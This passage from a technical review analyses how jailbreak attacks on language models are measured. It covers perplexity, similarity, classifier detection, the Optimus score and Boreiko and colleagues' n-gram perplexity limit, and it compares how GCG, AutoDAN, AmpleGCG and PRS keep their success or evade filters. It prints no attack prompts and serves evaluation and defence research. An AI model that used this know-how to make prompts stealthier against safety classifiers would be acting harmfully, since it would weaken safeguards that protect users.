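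Llama Guard 3, which judges whether content is unsafe, behaved in the opposite way. In one category with about 920 pairs, it called 8 of the plain requests and 445 of the jailbreak prompts safe. In another with about 2,760 pairs, the counts were 8 and 1,212.

Hossain and colleagues combined each of 125 original requests with 912 strategies, so most plain requests appear 912 times in these totals. The first Llama Guard category seems to consist almost entirely of one request, and the 1.8% for Prompt Guard may come mainly from two requests. The contrast between the classifiers makes sense given their purposes, but the percentages for plain requests are much less precise than the totals suggest.

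### The May 2026 comparison

Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, from May 2026, covers two existing methods and the prompt generators they trained. It does not show the usual order.

| Method and model | Similarity | Perplexity | Flagged by the smaller classifier | Flagged by the larger classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, Llama 2 | 0.64 | 141.5 | 72% | 92% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna 7B | 0.52 | 104.6 | 75% | 98% |
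| AmpleGCG, Llama 2 | 0.72 | 41.2 | 100% | 100% |
| AmpleGCG, Vicuna 7B | 0.73 | 43.0 | 100% | 100% |
| AmpleGCG, Vicuna 7B and Guanaco 7B | 0.71 | 40.3 | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned generator, Llama 3 | 0.64 | 24.3 | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned generator, Tulu 3 | 0.62 | 38.7 | 44% | 90% |

The results for a third generator, made from Vicuna 7B, match those for Tulu 3 in every row of the published table, including the standard deviations. Two different models are unlikely to produce identical figures, so the table here includes them only once. In the text, Hossain and colleagues say the classifiers flagged 29% to 51% of their generators' prompts, but this range leaves out the 90% for Tulu 3.

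AmpleGCG is a model trained to write suffixes like those of GCG. Its prompts had less than half the perplexity of AutoDAN's readable ones, although they should have had more. They also had higher similarity, so there was no trade-off between similarity and fluency across these two methods. Both classifiers still flagged every AmpleGCG prompt, despite the low perplexity.

#### Which AutoDAN?

Two different methods are called AutoDAN. Liu and colleagues' version gradually changes a long readable prompt using a genetic algorithm and paraphrasing, while Zhu and colleagues' version uses gradients to build a readable suffix. Hossain and colleagues cite Liu's version as their baseline but describe a gradient-guided search for suffixes, which sounds more like Zhu's.

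The scores do not show whether Hossain and colleagues used Liu's method or Zhu's. Similarities of 0.52 to 0.64 are consistent with a request inside a long frame, as in Liu's method, but the perplexities of 105 to 142 are not far from the 151 and 173 that *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) reports for Zhu's suffix version. If they used Liu's method, their table compares a framing attack with a suffix attack. If they used Zhu's, it compares two suffix attacks, and the usual difference between kinds of attack would not apply.

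#### Why is AmpleGCG's perplexity so low?

In the averaging model, a similarity of about 0.72 implies a suffix roughly as long as the request. If the request's tokens average 3 nats and the whole prompt has a perplexity of 41, the suffix tokens average about 4.4 nats, compared with 9 in the worked example. The suffix alone would have a perplexity of about 84, which is surprisingly low for machine-chosen fragments.

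Averaging across prompts cannot explain this, because a few extreme prompts would pull the mean up, and the standard deviations were only about 7. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far from a mean, fewer than one in 20,000 of the Llama 2 prompts could have a perplexity above 1,000. Nearly 90% of the suffix attacks in Alon and Kamfonas's collection exceeded that value.

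Averaging within each prompt is a better candidate explanation. Hossain and colleagues describe the score as the GPT-2 perplexity of the prompts, which leaves open whether the scored text also included a template or other fixed wording. With the worked example's values, adding about 127 ordinary tokens to a request and an odd suffix would lower the perplexity to 41. But if the encoder had received the same text, and the added wording was unrelated to the request, the similarity would have fallen to about 0.15. The added wording would need a cosine of about 0.65 with the request to keep the similarity near 0.72. One guess that fits both scores is that the perplexity calculation covered more text than the similarity calculation.

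Alternatively, the perplexity calculation may have covered little more than the request. The near-plain requests in Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam's study had a perplexity of 52.5 with GPT-2, not far above AmpleGCG's 40 to 43. The encoder must have received more than the request, or the similarity would have been 1. The classifiers must also have received more, because the larger one flagged every AmpleGCG prompt but hardly any plain requests.

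Repetition could also explain the low perplexity, as it did for the placeholder suffixes in Alon and Kamfonas's collection. The GCG prompts for Llama 3 in Hossain and colleagues' data had an average perplexity of 21.2 (standard deviation 4.4), so some of those searches may never have moved far from their starting text. AmpleGCG's suffixes might contain repeated fragments, but this is speculation. Measuring the perplexity of the request and the suffix separately, for even a few prompts, would show which explanation is right.

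### Studies that find the usual order

In other measurements, unreadable suffixes have far higher perplexity than readable prompts. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam report a GPT-2 perplexity of 15,896 for GCG, compared with 45 for PAIR and 24 to 27 for the persuasive rewrites. They did not score similarity, so their results support the usual order only for perplexity.

*Breaking the Assumptions* seems to offer further support, partly because of how it defines a "semantic" prompt. The audit uses the term only for prompts that have perplexity in the range of ordinary text and no compact part whose removal would neutralise the attack. Prompts chosen this way will be fluent whether or not framing attacks in general are. The audit also groups PAIR with GCG among attacks that produce statistically unusual strings, but cites a perplexity figure only for GCG. PAIR's measured average perplexity of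 37 to 60 places it with the readable prompts.

Although most studies agree on the order, their figures for GCG differ enormously.

| Study | Target model | Mean perplexity of GCG prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Llama 3 | 21 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Mistral | 33 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | 42 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Llama 2 | 977 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Vicuna 13B | 1,025 |
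| Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam | Average over all prompts | 15,896 |
| An and colleagues | Mistral v0.3 | 443,328 |
| An and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 577,671 |

The highest figure is about 27,000 times the lowest, even though both are for versions of Llama 3. A scorer that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 128,000 on any text. An and colleagues' averages are several times higher, so the scorer must often have given the actual tokens a probability far below 1 in 128,000.

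An and colleagues define a jailbreaking prompt as the request joined to its suffix. If the typical prompt had a perplexity of 577,671, and the request averaged 3 nats a token and the suffix was equally long, the suffix would have to average about 23.5 nats a token. Alternatively, a few extreme prompts may have raised the mean, or the score may have covered only the suffix. If it covered only the suffix, the perplexity of the whole prompt would be about 3,400, which is between the other two studies' higher figures. Both explanations are guesses, which would have been unnecessary if the paper had reported a median and stated which tokens were scored.

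These uncertainties affect the size of the gap more than the order. Unreadable suffixes probably have much higher perplexity than readable prompts under the same scorer and over the same span, but the ratio depends so much on the details that one study's figure should not be used in another.

### Trade-offs within one kind of attack

Comparing suffix attacks with framing attacks shows a trade-off between fluency and similarity. Within one kind of attack, however, the two can be unrelated or even rise together.

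For example, with the values from the first worked table, lengthening an odd suffix worsens both the similarity and fluency scores.

| Odd tokens after a 20-token request | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 148 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 403 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 1,097 |

In framing attacks, a longer frame lowers similarity but also lowers perplexity, which is an improvement (see the earlier table on length). Similarity and perplexity therefore rise and fall together as frame length changes, whereas they move in opposite directions as suffix length changes.

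A suffix's readability can be chosen separately from its length. An and colleagues compared GCG with Zhu's AutoDAN, running each method five times on each of the same 50 harmful requests. Both methods keep the request and add a suffix, but AutoDAN's average perplexity was 151 on Llama 3 8B and 173 on Mistral v0.3, thousands of times lower than GCG's. Making a suffix more readable need not lower similarity. In the averaging model, replacing 20 unrelated tokens with 20 loosely related ones would raise similarity from 0.71 to 0.87.

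In AutoDAN, making a prompt more fluent reduces its chance of getting a harmful answer. A weight sets the balance between the two, and An and colleagues used values of 90 to 150 for Llama 3 8B and 40 to 60 for Mistral v0.3. These different settings suggest that the best balance depends on the target model, so a suffix method may not have a single typical perplexity.

An attacker who rewrites a request has little reason to give up fluency for similarity, because close and distant paraphrases can both be perfectly fluent. The harder choice is how far to move from the request, since staying close risks refusal and moving away risks losing the intent. Perplexity measures fluency, so it is almost no use for assessing that choice.

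A correlation calculated over a mixed collection of prompts combines all these relations. A collection with many long frames and a few odd suffixes could show a strong trade-off, while one with suffixes of many lengths could show none. To find out whether similarity and fluency conflict, researchers should calculate the correlation separately for each kind of attack and compare prompts of similar length. Otherwise the result will depend heavily on how many prompts of each kind the collection contains.

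## Combining the measures into one score

A single score lets researchers rank prompts, but it also fixes how much a gain in one quality offsets a loss in another. Optimus, the score that Hossain and colleagues proposed in May 2026, combines a prompt's similarity to the original request with a classifier's estimate of how harmful the prompt looks. The ranking depends largely on its constants, and the paper offers little evidence that high-scoring prompts are better by any independent standard.

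### Why researchers want one number

Hossain and colleagues had 114,912 prompts and wanted to use the best as training data. With a single score, they could set a minimum and keep the 24,220 prompts above it. If they had kept the two measures separate, they would have had to decide which combinations of values were good enough.

*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) makes a similar case for evaluating whole language models. Removing every model that another model beat overall never cut the list by more than 48%, so a user still had to choose among the rest.

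The simplest single score is a weighted average, in which the weights set how much of one measure makes up for a loss in another. *xJailbreak* (2025) gives a prompt's intent score a weight of 0.8 and a second score a weight of 0.2, so one point of intent counts as much as four points of the other score.

The rate also depends on the units. In the previous section's worked example, a request with an odd suffix had a similarity of 0.71 and a perplexity of 403, while the same request in a fluent frame had a similarity of 0.58 and a perplexity of 20. If we divide perplexity by 10,000 and subtract the result from similarity, the suffix prompt scores higher, at 0.67 to 0.58. If we divide by 1,000 instead, the framed prompt scores higher, at 0.56 to 0.31.

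A harmonic mean is harder to raise with one very good value. For 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. It still contains a weight, as Amigó, Gonzalo and colleagues (2014) show in *Combining Evaluation Metrics via the Unanimous Improvement Ratio*. For two measures P and R, the general form is

F = 1 / (w/P + (1 − w)/R)

Most researchers set w to 0.5 as a neutral default. Amigó and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on systems that group web pages by the person they describe. A trivial method that put every page in its own group beat many real systems when w was 0.5, but came last when w was 0.2. The same system ranked first at both settings.

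### How Optimus works

Optimus takes two inputs. S is the cosine similarity between the original request and the jailbreak prompt. H is the probability, according to an entailment classifier, that the prompt is unsafe because it seeks dangerous content. The score is

J = [2S(1 − H) / (S + 1 − H)] × [1 / (1 + e^(α(S − s)))] × [1 / (1 + e^(−β(H − h)))]

The default constants are s = 0.8, h = 0.2 and α = β = 10.

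The first bracket is the harmonic mean of S and 1 − H, so it is high for prompts that stay close to the request without looking harmful. On its own, it would give a perfect score to an exact copy of the request that the classifier rated completely safe. The second bracket lowers the score of near-copies. It is close to 1 when S is low, 0.5 when S is 0.8, and close to 0.1 when S is 1. The third bracket lowers the score of prompts that look too harmless, and falls to 0.5 when H is 0.2.

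The table applies the default constants to three invented prompts.

| Prompt | S | H | Harmonic mean | Near-copy factor | Too-harmless factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the request | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Balanced | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Off-topic | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 |

The balanced prompt scores almost exactly the maximum possible, 0.471. Hossain and colleagues divide the scale into four tiers at 45%, 60% and 80% of that maximum: Safe/Failed below 0.212, Weak from 0.212, Moderate from 0.283 and Optimal from 0.377. The near-copy falls in the Safe/Failed tier even though it is openly harmful, so a low score does not mean that a prompt is safe.

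#### What H measures

The formula does not include perplexity, so two prompts with the same S and H get the same score even if one is fluent and the other ends in gibberish. In the paper's tables, the GCG suffix prompts made for Llama 2 had an average perplexity of 977, but those in the Optimal tier scored 0.43 on average, the same as Optimal prompts from the paper's fluent generators.

H is closer to a measure of stealth, but only against the classifier that calculates it, and it may be a poor guide to stealth against other detectors. Both versions of Prompt Guard flagged essentially all the prompts made with the SAA method for Llama 3, yet some of these prompts reached the Optimal tier. *Optimus*, the page for the software package that computes the score, labels that tier "stealth-optimal".

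An H of 0.43 is also ambiguous, since it could describe either a request whose harmful purpose is partly hidden or a harmless text that the classifier has trouble classifying. Cosine similarity mostly tracks the topic, so a question about how to prevent the harm could score well if the classifier has trouble with it.

### Where the optimum comes from

Hossain and colleagues describe the point S = 0.57, H = 0.43 as a "stealth-optimal" regime that success rates cannot reveal. They found this point by setting the formula's derivatives to zero, a calculation that uses no prompts or model responses.

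The default constants even force the two numbers to add up to 1. Because s = 1 − h and α = β, swapping S and 1 − H leaves the formula unchanged, so its single peak must lie where they are equal. If both equal x, the score becomes

x / (1 + e^(10(x − 0.8)))²

which is highest at x = 0.57.

The appendix gives two other settings, with different optima. The table also shows scores for two invented prompts. Prompt A has S = 0.75 and H = 0.30, and prompt B has S = 0.50 and H = 0.54.

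| Setting | s, h | α = β | Best S, H | Maximum | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (default) | 0.80, 0.20 | 10 | 0.57, 0.43 | 0.471 | 0.33 (Moderate) | 0.44 (Optimal) |
| Strict | 0.65, 0.40 | 20 | 0.50, 0.54 | 0.430 | 0.01 (Safe/Failed) | 0.43 (Optimal) |
| Lenient | 0.95, 0.05 | 3 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.330 | 0.32 (Optimal) | 0.31 (Optimal) |

Prompt A moves from the bottom tier to the top tier although its text stays the same. The ranking of the two prompts also changes, since A scores slightly higher than the other prompt under the lenient setting and lower under the other settings.

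Prompt A is closer to the request than B and also looks less harmful, so it is better on both qualities that raise the harmonic mean. B still scores higher under the default setting. Some such reversals are intended, because a near-copy or a prompt that has lost its harmful purpose should not score highest. But A is within both default limits, 0.8 and 0.2. The penalties begin well before those limits and together remove more than half of A's score.

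### Choosing the encoder and classifier

Hossain and colleagues tested every pairing of three encoders with three classifiers, and recommend the pair with the highest average score across all prompts, 0.193. The other eight pairs averaged between 0.155 and 0.181. According to the package page, a higher mean indicates "stronger detection".

This would be reasonable if every prompt in the collection were known to be a good jailbreak prompt. Nobody had established that, and all nine averages fall in the Safe/Failed tier. An encoder that gave every pair of texts a similarity of 0.57, combined with a classifier that always returned 0.43, would easily have ranked first. Every prompt would have scored 0.47, with no variation, even though neither model's output depended on the text.

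A better test would have asked people whether each prompt kept the request's intent and whether it looked harmful. The best encoder would be the one whose similarities most closely matched their judgements of intent, and the best classifier the one that most closely matched their judgements of harm. H also depends on the wording of the statement given to the classifier, so the statement needs the same test. The package's first example uses a different statement from the paper's.

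### Training and judging with the same score

Hossain and colleagues trained their generators on 24,220 prompts, all from the Moderate and Optimal tiers. They then used Optimus as one of the measures for comparing the generators with other methods. This favours generators that have learned whatever the score rewards, including its mistakes.

In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference and measure it in machine translation. They trained one model on randomly chosen examples and three others on examples selected with a different quality metric for each. In English-to-Chinese translation, the model that scored best on each of the three metrics was the one trained on that metric's selection. The filtered models also scored better than the random one on most of the other metrics, so the improvement was at least partly real, but the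 interference made it hard to tell which filter was best.

For the same reason, high Optimus scores are weak evidence that the paper's generators are good. The generators' low perplexity is more independent evidence of fluency, because Optimus does not include perplexity.

A second problem is that the paper reports the mean score within each tier, not the share of prompts that reach it. Any method's mean within the Moderate tier has to lie between 0.283 and 0.377. The paper's generators averaged 0.34 to 0.35 in that tier and AutoDAN averaged 0.30 to 0.32, which the paper cites as evidence of better quality. In the Optimal tier, the generators averaged 0.43 and AutoDAN averaged 0.43 to 0.44.

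A method with one good prompt in 500 could rank first in such a table. The Zulu translations aimed at Vicuna 7B averaged 0.46 in the Optimal tier, above the paper's own generators, although their similarity over all prompts was 0.20. The standard deviation of 0.00 suggests that the 0.46 average came from very few prompts, perhaps only one.

### The case for Optimus and the evidence offered

The objection that success rates treat very different prompts as equal is sound in principle. Optimus can also score a prompt without sending it to a target model, so it is practical for sorting a large collection.

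Hossain and colleagues illustrate this with 500 test prompts in 13 categories of cyberattack. Prompts about delivering exploit kits and prompts about implanting backdoors both had a success rate of 100%, but their mean scores were 0.334 and 0.232. They infer that the backdoor prompts used more direct wording and would be easier to detect. But the two groups contained only 12 and 4 prompts. A difference in scores also does not show that the score measures anything useful, since prompt length would also separate prompts with equal success rates.

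If low-scoring categories are easier to detect, the larger Prompt Guard should flag them more often. The paper's appendix allows a rough check of this. Across the 13 categories, the rank correlation between mean score and the share of prompts flagged is about −0.24, calculated here from the published tables. The correlation is negative, as expected, but too weak to mean much with so few categories. The tables also appear to cover different sets of prompts.

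The paper says the same 500 prompts show that Optimus predicts "operationally meaningful attack quality". A judge based on refusal phrases counted only two of them as failures. Optimus placed 206 in its two lowest tiers, so at least 204 low-scoring prompts counted as successes. With so few failures, the data cannot show whether the score predicts success under this judge. According to *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), evidence that a score measures harmful intent is not evidence that it predicts a harmful completion.

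The other checks do not fill the gap:

- A plot of real prompts has its peak in the same place as the theoretical one, but both use the same formula. The paper says that real prompts cluster near the peak, yet 79% of them scored too low for the Moderate tier.
- Two experts reviewed 300 prompts, but only to check the attack categories assigned to them.
- The paper describes having a language model rate similarity of intent and harmfulness from 1 to 5, then combining the ratings with the Optimus formula. It reports no results. Even good agreement would have supported the two inputs and not the way the formula combines them.

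With the rating scale used in the last of these checks, the formula can give a lower score to a prompt that preserves more of the intent. A similarity rating of 3 means partial preservation of intent, and 4 means full preservation with indirection. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these become 0.5 and 0.75. If harmfulness has the middle rating, 0.5, the prompt that keeps only part of the intent scores 0.45 and the one that keeps all of it scores 0.36. The formula was designed for cosine similarities, where a very high value often means copied wording. When similarity is a direct rating of intent, the near-copy penalty instead lowers the scores of prompts that fully preserve the intent.

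Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that they report no human evaluation results for the generated prompts. They point instead to StrongREJECT's close agreement with human judgement, but StrongREJECT scores responses, so that agreement does not validate Optimus.

*JailMeter* (2026), a framework for evaluating jailbreak attacks, reports a more useful check of a similar constant. It measured the accuracy of its evaluations on 200 samples at each of 11 values of its balance parameter. Accuracy barely changed, so the exact value mattered little. A similar test of Optimus would need human judgements of which prompts are better.

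### Keeping the measures apart

The alternative to a single score is to report similarity, perplexity and detection separately. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a single indicator can hide what each factor contributes. Separate figures also suit benchmark builders and defenders, because the two groups need different measures.

Separate averages can still hide a split between near-copies and distant prompts, as PAIR's average similarity probably did. Equal numbers of prompts with similarity scores of 0.98 and 0.10 would average 0.54, close to the supposed optimum. A scatter plot with one point per prompt would show the two groups. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends plotting trade-offs for engineering results.

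Researchers can then shorten the list without choosing weights. One prompt dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and strictly better on at least one. The prompts that no other prompt dominates form the Pareto frontier. *BlackDAN* (2024) ranks jailbreak prompts this way, with semantic consistency as one of its measures. Of the two invented prompts above, A dominates B on closeness to the request and harmless appearance, so B would drop off the list.

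*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) compares language models by a stricter rule, which removes a model only if another is better on every measure. This keeps models that tie on the one measure a user cares about.

The choice of rule affects Hossain and colleagues' main comparison. When results are compared on similarity, perplexity and the larger Prompt Guard's flags, the usual definition keeps four of the seven distinct sets of results, those of the Llama 3 generator and the three versions of AmpleGCG. The stricter rule also keeps AutoDAN for Llama 2, because AutoDAN's similarity score there equals the Llama 3 generator's to two decimal places. The three versions of AmpleGCG have almost the same scores, so keeping all of them adds very little information.

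A frontier also always includes extreme cases. The plain request is on it because its similarity is 1, and the prompt with the lowest perplexity is on it even if that prompt has nothing to do with the request. Researchers therefore need to remove prompts that no longer express the request's intent before they look for a frontier. Being on the frontier also doesn't guarantee that an option is useful. In Steinle's study, about half of the models on the frontier never came first under any of 100 million randomly drawn sets of weights.

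If a project needs a single ranking, it can test how easily that ranking changes. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark for financial tasks, ranked 13 models by the mean of nine measures, then removed each measure in turn and ranked the models again. The lowest agreement with the original ranking was a Kendall's tau of 0.974, where 1 means an identical order. Amigó and colleagues look at how often one system beats another on every measure at once, because no choice of weights can reverse such a win. When one system had many of these wins over another, the difference between them was much more likely to hold on a new set of test cases.

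## Comparing attacks under a fixed limit on perplexity

Researchers can set a perplexity limit that every prompt must meet and then compare attacks only by how often they succeed. A prompt above the limit counts as a failure, and a prompt far below it earns no extra credit, so researchers don't have to score fluency or decide how much weight to give it. In the main test of this method, attacks known for unreadable text kept most of their success after their designers adapted them to the limit. However, the limit was loose enough that unreadable prompts could pass it.

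### The precedent from image research

Researchers who study image classifiers have long compared attacks this way. An attacker takes a picture that a model classifies correctly and alters it until the model makes a mistake. Under a common rule, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write such rules as

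d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where x is the original input, x′ is the altered one, d is a measure of distance and ε is the limit. They give these limits two purposes. A limit can reflect what a real attacker must do, such as keeping a change unnoticed. It also makes comparison meaningful, because an attacker with no limits can usually defeat any defence. Their table of differences between the two fields lists "no constraints" for language models.

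Applying the same limit to every attack helps show whether one succeeds more often because it is a better attack or because its rules are looser. Among attacks that replace words with synonyms, a newer one had reported more success than an older one, but it also had more lenient rules about which replacements were acceptable. When Morris and colleagues ran both search methods under the same rules on 1,000 film reviews, the older one succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under the lenient rules and by 12.0% to 10.6% under strict ones, though the second gap could be due to chance. The comparison did not equalize the number of queries, and the older method sent the classifier at least 40 times as many.

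Image research also shows how a fixed limit can mislead. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that simple detectors caught nearly all the images that a standard attack had altered within the limit of 8. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), researchers had studied small changes to images as a toy problem, in the hope that a solution would generalise. However, the best defences were optimised for the limit itself and did not seem to help against other attacks. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark for image models, runs a standard set of attacks but also invites adaptive ones, to discourage defences that only fit the standard test.

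The comparison with images is imperfect, partly because an image limit restricts the distance from an original, which makes it more like a minimum similarity than a maximum perplexity. Another difference, which Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, is that image attacks need a limit to keep the correct answer fixed, since replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog changes the answer. This reason does not apply to jailbreaks, because a harmful reply is harmful whatever prompt produced it. Rando and colleagues conclude that no limit on jailbreak prompts is meaningful in the same way, but they still recommend narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work. A perplexity limit can define such a problem, provided that nobody treats the prompts it excludes as harmless.

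### A limit based on pairs of tokens

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Valentyn Boreiko and colleagues, ICML 2025) proposes such a limit. A threat model states what an attacker is allowed to do. In this one, the attacker may use only prompts that could plausibly occur in ordinary text.

To decide what is plausible, Boreiko and colleagues counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in a collection of a trillion tokens. The share of a's occurrences that b follows gives an estimate of the probability of b after a. A pair that never occurs would have a probability of zero and make the perplexity infinite, so the estimates need smoothing, which reserves a little probability for unseen pairs. The simplest kind adds one to the count of every possible pair:

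p(b | a) = (count(a, b) + 1) / (count(a) + V)

Suppose V, the number of tokens in the vocabulary, is 32,000 and token a occurs 10 million times. A token that follows it 100,000 times has a probability of about 1 in 100, or 4.6 nats of surprise. A token that never follows it has a probability of about 1 in 10 million, or 16.1 nats.

Boreiko and colleagues measure perplexity over windows of eight tokens and set the threshold at 38,276, at which 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

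This number is far above the perplexities in earlier sections, partly because it is hard to predict a token from only the one before it. But the limit is also generous, since half the pairs in a window could be absent from a trillion tokens of text without breaking it. With the values above, a window of four common pairs and four unseen ones has a perplexity of about 31,700 and passes. A fifth unseen pair raises the perplexity to about 134,000.

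#### Counts or a neural scorer?

Perplexity computed from counts is the same whichever model a prompt targets. If the target model computes it instead, both the scores and the limit can differ between models. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) set each model's limit at the 90th percentile of perplexity on the same 5,000 ordinary chat requests, which gave 536 for Qwen2.5-7B, 378 for Llama 3 8B, 304 for Llama 3 70B and 245 for Mistral-7B. If an attack succeeds more often on one of these models than on another, the difference may come partly from the filter.

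Counts are also easy to inspect, because a researcher can look up the pairs in a rejected window and see which ones caused the rejection. Boreiko and colleagues studied successful prompts this way and found that effective attacks exploit uncommon pairs. Some of these pairs never occur in ordinary text, while others are typical of particular sources, such as Reddit or computer code.

Repetition easily lowers neural perplexity but has little effect on this score. The calculation ignores everything before the previous token, so a pair of tokens has the same probability the tenth time as the first. For the same reason, nonsense made of common pairs, such as "the end of the day of the end of the day", would easily stay within the limit.

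Boreiko and colleagues also compared their limit with one based on neural perplexity. Adapted attacks had a success rate of 0.62 under both limits, but theirs requires far less computation because it looks up counts instead of running a language model. This result suggests that the two limits restrict attacks about equally, though they may accept different prompts.

### Success before and after adaptation

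In their main experiment, Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten models, using 300 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They measured each attack without the perplexity limit and again after adapting it to satisfy the limit. Two attacks, GCG and PRS, search for effective tokens. PRS also uses a handwritten template and appears to be the method called SAA in Hossain and colleagues' comparison. The other three aim to produce readable text.

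| Attack | Average success without the limit | Average success within the limit | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 0.89 | 0.82 | 92% |
| GCG | 0.28 | 0.24 | 86% |
| Most successful readable attack | 0.22 | 0.19 | 86% |
| Second readable attack | 0.13 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Third readable attack | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% |

GCG is known for producing gibberish, but it kept most of its success under the limit, and the order of the five attacks did not change. High perplexity in an unconstrained attack therefore does not prove that the attack needs it. A search scored only on making a harmful answer more likely does not favour common pairs of tokens, even where they would work as well.

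Most of the perplexities behind the trade-offs in earlier sections came from attacks that were not required to produce fluent text. They describe what the methods produce by default, which is useful for detecting those methods in their current form. To measure how much success an attacker must give up for lower perplexity, researchers have to impose a limit on perplexity and let the attack adapt to it.

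A perplexity limit appears to reduce GCG's success much more when the attack is not adapted to it. In *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), a perplexity filter with a threshold of 1,000 cut the success rate of a GCG-based attack from 64.7% to 1.0%, but that of an attack with more predictable suffixes only from 76.9% to 76.0%. The filter was applied to finished prompts, so the drop for GCG does not show that the attack depends on gibberish. The filter's threshold was also probably much stricter than Boreiko and colleagues' limit, so adaptation explains only part of the difference between the two studies.

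A difference in strictness also helps explain why these results differ from those of *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, in which only 20% of adapted prompts passed a windowed filter. That filter flagged nearly 9% of ordinary instructions on average, while the 38,276 threshold flags 0.1% of ordinary text. The adaptation methods of 2023 were also weaker. Token-search attacks can evidently avoid the very rarest pairs without losing much effectiveness, but they may lose much more if they have to read like ordinary prose.

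Boreiko and colleagues also consider a stricter threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary text, 50 times as much as the main one. This would be a serious drawback in a deployed filter but matters less when comparing attacks. Any prompt that meets the stricter threshold also meets the looser one, so if attacks searched perfectly, their success rate could only fall or stay the same as the limit tightened. How quickly it fell would then be a better measure of how much requiring fluency hinders attacks than the success rate at a single threshold.

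#### How strong is the advantage of token search?

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks based on token search significantly outperform recent attacks that use a language model to write prompts. PRS's score strongly supports this, at 0.82 against 0.19 for the best readable attack, but GCG leads that attack by only 0.05. PRS also uses a handwritten template, so its success cannot be credited to the search alone. A fairer test would give every method the same template or remove it from PRS.

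The paper also finds that attacks succeed less often against modern safety-trained models than earlier papers reported. The perplexity limit can explain little of this, because GCG's average success rate was only 0.28 without it. The choice of models and judge probably matters more, and the paper tests judges separately.

Low success within the limit is weak evidence that a model is safe. As Schwinn and colleagues explain, an attack gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because a better search might find prompts that this one missed. In the table, GCG failed about three quarters of the time within the limit, but PRS succeeded 82% of the time. For the same reason, if an attack succeeds less often after adaptation, the limit may have excluded every working prompt, or the search may have missed one that was still allowed.

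### What the limit rejects and accepts

The 99.9% pass rate applies to the kind of text Boreiko and colleagues used to set the threshold. When they tested ordinary text in other languages, the limit rejected 68.7% of the Finnish but none of the Chinese. A harmful request in fluent Finnish would therefore often count as a failed attack even if the model answered it, while an attack in Chinese would face almost no restriction.

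Tokenization may explain this result. Some tokenizers built mainly for English break Chinese characters into a small set of byte codes, and pairs of these codes can be common even in an unusual sentence. They break Finnish words into fragments of Latin letters that seldom occur together in English. If this is the reason, scrambled Chinese might pass as easily as good Chinese, and the 0% rejection rate would not be evidence of fluency. Setting a separate threshold for each language, based on ordinary text in that language, would make the pass rates equal, though the limit would still require counts from enough text in each language.

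The limit has little effect on readable attacks in English. It did not lower the success rate of two of the three in the experiment, which fits the result in *Breaking the Assumptions*, where a perplexity filter flagged no readable prompts at any threshold. Ranking such attacks under this limit will usually give the same order as ranking them by success rate alone.

Passing the perplexity limit also doesn't guarantee that people would find a prompt natural. Morris and colleagues tested naturalness for their synonym attack by asking people to tell real film reviews from altered ones. Accuracy was 69.2% before they tightened the limits on meaning and grammar and 58.8% afterwards, when guessing would give 50%. The tighter limits made the alterations harder to notice, but people still did better than guessing, even though those limits were far more demanding than a rule about pairs of tokens.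 The same test on adapted jailbreak prompts would show how much the perplexity limit improves readability.

The limit also doesn't require a prompt to stay similar to the original request. A prompt that drops the request's most important detail can pass, and it will count as a success if the judge accepts the weaker answer. Adding a minimum cosine similarity would wrongly exclude some prompts. In the earlier worked example, a minimum of 0.65 would exclude the framed prompt but accept the one with an odd suffix, even though both contain the whole request. A direct judgement of whether the prompt still makes the original request would be a better second condition.

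### Other limits in use

Researchers have not settled on a common perplexity limit. *One Leak Away* (2025) treats prompts as natural if their perplexity is below 150 under Llama 2 7B Chat. Boreiko and colleagues' neural limit, calculated over the whole prompt with a model from the same family, was about 15,900, roughly a hundred times higher. A prompt with a perplexity of 1,000 would exceed the first limit but fall well within the second. The lower limit is meant to identify typical language, while the higher one excludes only extremely unusual text, so a paper that reports success "under a perplexity limit" has to state which kind it used.

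Some later work treats the token-pair model as a defence rather than as a rule for comparing attacks. *Broken-Token* (2025), which proposes a filter for encoded prompts, describes it as a guardrail. The calculation is the same in both uses, but the acceptable errors are different. A service with Finnish users could not deploy a filter that rejects two thirds of their ordinary text, but those errors would not matter in a benchmark of English prompts.

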